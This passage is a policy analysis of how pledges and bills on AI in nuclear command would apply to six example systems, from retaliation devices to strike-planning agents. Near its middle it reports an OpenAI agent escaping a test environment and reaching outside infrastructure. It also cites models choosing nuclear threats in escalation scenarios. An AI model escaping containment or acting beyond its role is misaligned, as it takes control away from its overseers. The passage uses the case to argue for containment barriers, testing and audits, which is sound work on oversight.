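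Speed is a less certain benefit. If software analyzes a warning in one minute instead of five, a leader could spend the other four thinking, but the military could also use them to act sooner. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* says the American, Chinese and Russian militaries are racing to bring AI into nuclear command for what the Pentagon calls "decision advantage". Saltini warns that one country's progress may push its rivals to match it or change their doctrines. Faster analysis on every side would then give no leader more time than before.

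These benefits are a good reason not to ban all AI from nuclear command, but a weaker reason to single out generative AI, because a promise of human control that applies to any technology would also allow a maintenance program or a cross-check between sensors. Language models may have safe uses too. Saltini suggests that their tendency to make things up could help in training and war games, where an unlikely scenario does no harm and may teach officers something.

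### Company terms and "any lawful use"

Suppliers' own rules once seemed to offer some protection. Rivera and colleagues reported in January 2024 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta categorically prohibited military uses of their models. Hegseth's order on "any lawful use" changed that two years later.

Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against fully autonomous weapons and against mass surveillance within the United States. Liang reports that the Pentagon responded in February and March with unprecedented coercive measures, cutting the company off from government contracts and labeling it a supply chain risk. Responsible Statecraft reported in June that the two sides were still in a legal battle. OpenAI, by contrast, was among the four companies that had accepted use for all lawful purposes.

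Neither of Anthropic's two disputed safeguards mentioned nuclear weapons. The one on autonomous weapons might have stopped a model from launching a missile by itself, but it is unclear whether it would have stopped the model from drafting options for a president. The accounts by Liang and Responsible Statecraft mention no nuclear clause in the other companies' agreements. If "all lawful purposes" is the only limit, the models may be used for anything legal, and the policy statement that Congress passed in 2024 does not forbid any particular nuclear use.

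The dispute therefore strengthens the case for public rules that cover general-purpose models, because a company's refusal protects the public only until the Pentagon finds another supplier. Opponents of a separate rule can reply that Congress could restrict AI in general, since any such law would automatically narrow what counts as lawful use. That reply is convincing for the launch decision but less so for advice, which the nuclear bans in the Senate defense bill and Slotkin's bill do not clearly cover.

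A change of supplier can also change the advice. In the escalation scenarios of Jensen and colleagues, the share of answers that chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% to 23%, depending on the model. If a contract dispute forced a command to replace its model, officers might receive more aggressive options the next week, even though the pledge and the people overseeing the system were the same. Jensen and colleagues recommend testing each system in the exact configuration that an organization will use, including its instructions, documents and tools. A government could require these tests for generative models, and repeat them after every update or change of supplier, while its pledge of human control continued to cover all machines.

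## Which wording would cover which systems?

A rule against any machine selecting, recommending or executing nuclear use would clearly ban an automatic retaliation device. Read literally, it would also ban the software that steers a missile. A ban on generative models would leave the retaliation device legal. A general promise of human control would allow almost anything that people supervise, so its effect would depend on how much supervision counts as control. A few extra words would fix only some of these problems.

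### Five clauses and six systems

These five clauses are illustrations and do not come from any pledge or bill:

1. Human-control clause: "People will control every decision to use nuclear weapons, and every action critical to informing that decision or carrying it out."
2. AI ban: "No government will use artificial intelligence in the decision to launch a nuclear weapon."
3. Generative ban: "No government will use generative or general-purpose AI models anywhere in nuclear command, control and communications."
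4. Function rule: "No machine, whatever its technology, may select, recommend or execute the use of nuclear weapons."
5. Layered text: the human-control clause, followed by "If a learned or general-purpose model contributes to such a decision, the people deciding must know this, be able to check its output by other means, and have the time and authority to reject it. The government will test each model as installed, and again after every change."

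Most of the extra duties in the layered text come from the European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026), a commentary on an appeal by Nobel laureates. The commentary lists these duties as the minimum leaders need when they use AI-generated assessments. The duty to test follows the advice of Jensen and colleagues.

The six test systems are:

- a retaliation device that runs on if-then rules and, once a leader has switched it on, launches missiles by itself if it detects nuclear explosions and can't reach anyone in command
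- a warning computer that calculates missile paths with hand-written formulas
- a neural network on a satellite that labels infrared images "launch" or "no launch"
- a language model that condenses intelligence reports into one page for the leader
- a multimodal agent that reads images, radar tracks and reports, then drafts three strike options
- the software that guides a missile after launch and sets off its warhead

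The warning computer, the classifier, the language model and the agent all report to people, and only the leader can order a launch.

| System | Human-control clause | AI ban | Generative ban | Function rule | Layered text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retaliation device | Disputed | Disputed | Allowed | Banned | Disputed |
| Warning computer | Allowed under human control | Disputed | Allowed | Probably allowed | Allowed under human control |
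| Satellite classifier | Allowed under human control | Disputed | Depends how engineers built it | Probably allowed | Allowed with extra duties |
| Language model's summary | Allowed under human control | Disputed | Depends where staff use it | Disputed | Allowed with extra duties |
| Agent drafting options | Allowed under human control | Disputed | Banned if planning is part of NC3 | Probably banned | Allowed with extra duties |
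| Guidance and fuzing | Disputed | Allowed | Allowed | Disputed | Disputed |

### Human control with no machine named

The retaliation device, like Perimeter, is disputed because the clause does not specify whether switching it on in advance counts as the human decision. Adding the sentence "Switching on a machine before an attack does not count as control" would settle the point.

Guidance and fuzing are disputed because the decision is arguably still being carried out until the warhead explodes, and nobody controls a ballistic missile in flight. Conventional weapons raise the same problem. Su and colleagues note that some people worry about guided munitions that humans launch but do not supervise until impact. The US Department of Defense prefers to speak of human judgment rather than control, partly because constant control of a weapon in flight is nearly impossible.

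Ending the duty of control "when the weapon is launched" would work for a ballistic missile, but not for Poseidon, the nuclear-armed underwater drone that Russia is reportedly developing. It could leave its submarine long before anyone had decided to attack, and a pledge that ended at launch would then allow the drone's software to make that decision. It would be safer to end the duty when a person has irrevocably ordered the weapon to strike a particular target.

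The clause's main loophole is that a person who merely approves a system's output could satisfy it. An officer who presses "confirm" whenever the screen turns red is arguably in control, and it would be hard to prove otherwise from the text alone. If a government applied the clause strictly to close this loophole, it would cause delays. A satellite that discards ordinary images on board would have to send them all down for people to examine, and a leader with minutes to decide might get a warning later than before.

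### Bans on AI and on generative models

Most of the disputes under the AI ban come from the terms "artificial intelligence" and "in." Whether "artificial intelligence" includes the if-then rules in the retaliation device and the formulas in the warning computer depends on the definition. The word "in" is as unclear as "for" in the Senate defense bill. The classifier, the summary and the agent are legal if the ban only stops AI from *making* the decision, but illegal if AI may play no part in it.

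An article in Iran Daily proposes banning "AI-controlled nuclear launch authority" instead. "Authority" is a better word than "in the decision", because a model that gives advice has no authority to launch. But this wording again opens the AI ban's main loophole, because a leader who signs whatever the model recommends keeps all the authority while having very little control.

The wider reading, by contrast, would block useful warning aids, such as a machine-learning program that cross-checks missile counts against sensor data.

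What the generative ban covers depends on how NC3 is defined, and governments define it differently. According to Su and colleagues, the American definition includes planning and situational awareness, while the Chinese one mainly covers the software and applications of technical command systems. An agent that drafts strike options would therefore fall under the American definition, as planning, but perhaps not the Chinese one. The language model's summary could fall outside both if an intelligence agency produces it on its own network and then sends it over.

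The classifier is legal if engineers trained it from scratch to sort images. If they started with a general-purpose model and limited it to two answers, the ban might apply. This makes relabeling the main loophole. A supplier could sell the restricted model as a "sensor processor", or a command could move it to an office outside NC3.

Su and colleagues suggest an international ban on autonomous nuclear weapon systems, but warn that a state could evade it in the same way, by classifying a system as conventional. They would therefore consider extending the ban to every platform that *can* carry nuclear weapons. The equivalent here would be to cover any generative model whose output reaches NC3, wherever it runs. That would include the relabeled office, but also a large share of ordinary intelligence work.

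The ban on generative AI would also stop some harmless uses. Staff could not use a language model to search a radio's maintenance manuals or to draft a translation of a rival's hotline message.

### A rule by function

The function rule bans the retaliation device because the device executes the launch. It is the only one of the five clauses that, as written, bans the device without any argument about its software or when the leader switched it on.

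The word "recommend" is harder to apply. A warning computer that reports six incoming missiles recommends nothing, so it is probably legal, and so is the classifier. This would be less clear in a country that planned to launch as soon as it had a confirmed warning, because everyone in the room would know that the alarm meant they should launch.

The agent that drafts strike options is probably illegal. It picks three options from a much larger number and leaves the leader to choose among them. This is at least a form of selection, even though its operators might say that it only lists the three options and doesn't rank them.

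The main loophole in a rule that bans AI advice but allows AI summaries is that a summary can work as advice. A language model might write, "The enemy's next salvo would destroy most of our missiles within nine minutes." That sentence contains no recommendation, but it pushes the reader toward launching. Leaving out a report that cast doubt on the warning could have the same effect. No wording can fully separate informing from advising, since human briefers mix the two all the time. Drafters could also ban summaries, but then the leader would have to read the raw reports or rely on fewer of them.

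The rule's main drawback is that it bans accepted software. Guidance and fuzing programs help to execute a strike, and so do the computers that pass a launch order to the crews. Replacing "execute" with "initiate" would exempt them, but it would also permit a system that sent a president's order straight to the missiles without a crew. Drafters who want a crew would need to add that a person must act before each launch.

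A rule based on function also needs a way to keep a machine to its function. The European Leadership Network mentions a recent breach in which an OpenAI agent escaped a test environment and reached outside infrastructure. It concludes that assurances about a model's behavior are not enough and that layered barriers must keep AI tools away from data and functions outside their role, though it doesn't take the breach as evidence that a language model could get into nuclear command. An agent that is only allowed to summarize should therefore have no connection that would let it do anything else.

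### The layered text

The layered text begins with the same sentence as the human-control clause, so it has the same two disputed cells, and the same additions would fix them. Its extra duties make a difference for the classifier, the language model and the agent.

These duties narrow the loophole that lets a person merely approve an AI's output. An officer with thirty seconds to respond and no other source of information would not meet them. Officials could still comply in form only, for example by adding a line to every briefing paper saying that AI had contributed to it. Leaders would soon stop noticing the line, and they would not know which sentences to doubt. A more useful notice would mark the claims that came from a model and name the reports they were based on.

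A supplier could still pass off a learned model as ordinary software, but would escape only the extra tests. The promise of human control would still apply. Under the generative ban, a supplier who did this would escape the whole rule.

The main drawback is slower maintenance. An urgent security fix counts as a change, so the government would have to retest the model before using it or switch it off in the meantime. Drafters could allow a short list of fixes that need only a quick check, but developers would then be tempted to add larger changes to the list. The text also allows any system that meets its conditions. People who want the multimodal agent kept out of nuclear planning would consider this the text's biggest fault.

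### What another country could check

In a security dilemma, each country's precautions look like threats to the others. According to the Observer Research Foundation, non-nuclear states have argued that the difficulty of verifying how far nuclear-armed states have integrated AI makes this dilemma worse.

A government can read a rival's published doctrine, budgets and contracts, photograph its command posts and watch its exercises. It might learn that the rival's military bought a language model, but it would not learn whether a person or a program had judged the most recent warning.

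Inspectors inside a command center would struggle to identify generative AI, because very different detectors can give the same answer. They would need the model's files and training records, and would have to trace every connection to other buildings in case the model ran elsewhere. Technicians could also replace a file after the inspectors left.

Checking who must act would be easier, because inspectors could do it without knowing anything about the software. They could ask the hosts to feed a simulated attack into the warning system, have every officer withhold approval, and see whether a launch order still reached the crews. They could also enter a false missile count and see whether the officers could reject it.

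But a drill only shows the arrangements in place that day. If a government left an automatic mode on for one day in 100, chosen at random, ten surprise inspections would have only about a 10% chance of finding it (1 − 0.99<sup>10</sup>). A government that meant to cheat could lower that chance further by switching the mode off when inspectors arrived.

States also have a good reason to keep their procedures secret, because an enemy with a full list of the people who must approve a launch would know whom to kill and whose communications to jam. No nuclear power is likely to let a rival's inspectors watch its launch drills soon, so the advantage of checking procedures is mostly theoretical between rivals. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation considers a binding treaty on nuclear command impossible for now because of distrust and suspicion of cheating.

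Both kinds of check become realistic inside one country. In September 2026, Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association proposed that military officials report regularly on the AI tools they use in nuclear operations, and that independent auditors check their practices. Auditors with security clearances could read purchase records and source code as well as watch drills. Other governments would still have to trust the auditors' findings. The UN General Assembly has asked for less. Its 2025 resolution urges nuclear-weapon states to inform relevant forums voluntarily, and "without prejudice to national security".

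### Proposals published since 2024

Emily Crawford, a law professor at the University of Sydney, provides the most complete draft in *The Need for an International Law-Informed Code of Conduct* (2026). Her code has 15 rules for nuclear command, each a single sentence with a longer commentary. She proposes a non-binding code because she thinks a treaty is unlikely, and she models it on an existing code on missile proliferation.

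Her Rule 14 calls for humans in the decision chain and says that no decision to launch should be left to "artificial intelligence software". On its own, this wording might not cover the if-then retaliation device. Rule 7 does cover it, because at least two authorized people would have to agree to any launch. The commentary on Rule 7 also advises against letting "automation or artificial intelligence" replace them, though only "at present".

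Read literally, Rule 7 would end the US President's sole authority to order a launch. It covers "all launch decisions" as well as the steps that carry them out, so a second person would have to agree with the President. Many people would welcome that, but it would be a much bigger change than a rule about software.

Crawford's Rule 13 could also affect general-purpose models, though it doesn't name them. Under this rule, technology essential to nuclear command should not be shared beyond the systems that strictly need it, because wider use gives attackers more chances to find its weaknesses. A nuclear command's dependence on a commercial language model that millions of people also used would be hard to reconcile with that. However, the commentary applies the rule to software "unique" to nuclear command, which would exclude such a model.

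Other proposals are broader and don't single out generative models. The Rome Declaration, which the Nobel laureates' assembly adopted in July 2026, calls for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command and launch systems. The word "reckless" would let governments keep safe uses, but each government would probably consider its own integration careful. Kimball suggests a formal commitment, ideally a binding one, to "effective human control over any decision to use nuclear weapons". That wording doesn't mention any machine, and "effective" is meant to rule out mere approval. He would also add automated "firebreaks" to command systems to block AI-enabled actions that lead to nuclear escalation.

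Since governments are unlikely to agree on new limits quickly, many proposals concern confidence-building measures, which are steps that reassure rivals without restricting weapons:

- Su and colleagues suggest hotlines for AI-related operations, particularly between India and Pakistan, and national declarations on how each country uses AI in its nuclear forces.
- The European Leadership Network suggests voluntary exchanges on national principles of human control and advance notice of exercises with autonomous systems.
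- Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won’t discuss China’s growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) recommends adding AI-caused emergencies to the two countries' crisis protocols and exercises.
- The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation would start with unofficial or semi-official talks, or with one country acting alone, as the US President did with some nuclear forces in 1991.

Governments could also conduct fail-safe reviews, in which each examines its own safeguards against mistaken or unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. The signatories of a statement published by the European Leadership Network (2026) recommend such reviews to every nuclear-armed country and point out that they need no "negotiation, treaty, or verification". A government can therefore start one easily, but it could also do the review badly without anyone noticing.

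Su and colleagues would also regulate behavior instead of equipment. They cite the Soviet–American agreements of 1972 on incidents at sea and 1989 on dangerous military activities, which set out how forces should act near one another. They doubt that states would accept blanket bans on a capability that might give them an advantage. A rule about behavior avoids the need to define AI, though someone still has to detect violations.

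It is unclear where governments would negotiate any of this. The five nuclear-weapon states recognized by the Non-Proliferation Treaty have sponsored a dialogue of experts and young scholars on nuclear risk since 2009, but as of early 2025 it did not cover AI, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025). They also disagree with other countries about what belongs in such talks. In *Nuclear Risk Reduction*, Opatowski (2026) reviewed a decade of official proposals and found no common understanding of what risk reduction includes. Some governments include rules on technology, while others accept only traditional arms control tools.

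### Amend, interpret or start again?

A government that wants better wording must also decide what to do with its existing pledges. Because these are not treaties, they have no amendment procedure, and the governments that made them can issue a new version. A revision of the 2022 formula could define "critical" or specify that switching on a machine in advance does not count as control, and everyone would then have one text to refer to.

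Reopening a text risks letting others weaken it. The 2023 declaration on military AI lost its nuclear sentence this way. Depp's explanation is that the sentence might have seemed to legitimize nuclear weapons. Su and colleagues support this, reporting that officials from non-nuclear states raised the worry in closed meetings. If France, the United Kingdom and the United States reopened their formula to add a definition, one of them might remove "informing", the word most likely to restrict the use of AI in warning systems.

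An agreed interpretation keeps the existing wording and explains what it means. The 2022 paper does not mention AI, but SIPRI (2025) concludes that the paper's promises of human control and enough time to decide suggest some self-restraint in adopting AI for nuclear command, as well as backup measures. Governments could also interpret their pledges officially. China and the United States, for example, might state that "human control" in their Lima sentence applies to any machine and requires a human decision after the warning of an attack.

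This only works if both sides sign it. One government's interpretation does not bind the other, and it might suggest that the words previously meant something else. The Iran Daily article describes a similar problem with nuclear testing, where governments differ over whether a "zero yield" test ban strictly forbids any release of fission energy, and the ambiguity has led to allegations against Russia and China. The article recommends that the five permanent members of the Security Council set up a working group on definitions, with no new treaty commitments. A similar group could work on "human control".

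The third choice is a separate statement, and a recent example is what Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed about military AI. They met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the agreement the next day. According to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, he said that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes" and that SI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how this will work.

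"SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. The White House said after an earlier summit in September that the two leaders had agreed to use the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The term ordinarily means a machine far more capable than people, which describes none of the six test systems. If it is only a new name for AI here, the wording covers the same systems as before. But a government could later argue that a satellite classifier, or even a language model, was never "super intelligence", relabeling a whole field instead of a single product.

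In the same interview, Bessent also said that both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". This wording names no technology, so it would cover both the retaliation device and the multimodal agent. However, "involved" is a low standard, and he was not speaking specifically about nuclear weapons.

A separate statement leaves the old text unchanged but can cast doubt on it. Officials may quote the newer, vaguer wording, and readers could wonder whether "major military actions" has replaced the clearer promise about the decision to use nuclear weapons. One sentence reaffirming the Lima statement would prevent this. Chatham House recommended such a reaffirmation in May. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.
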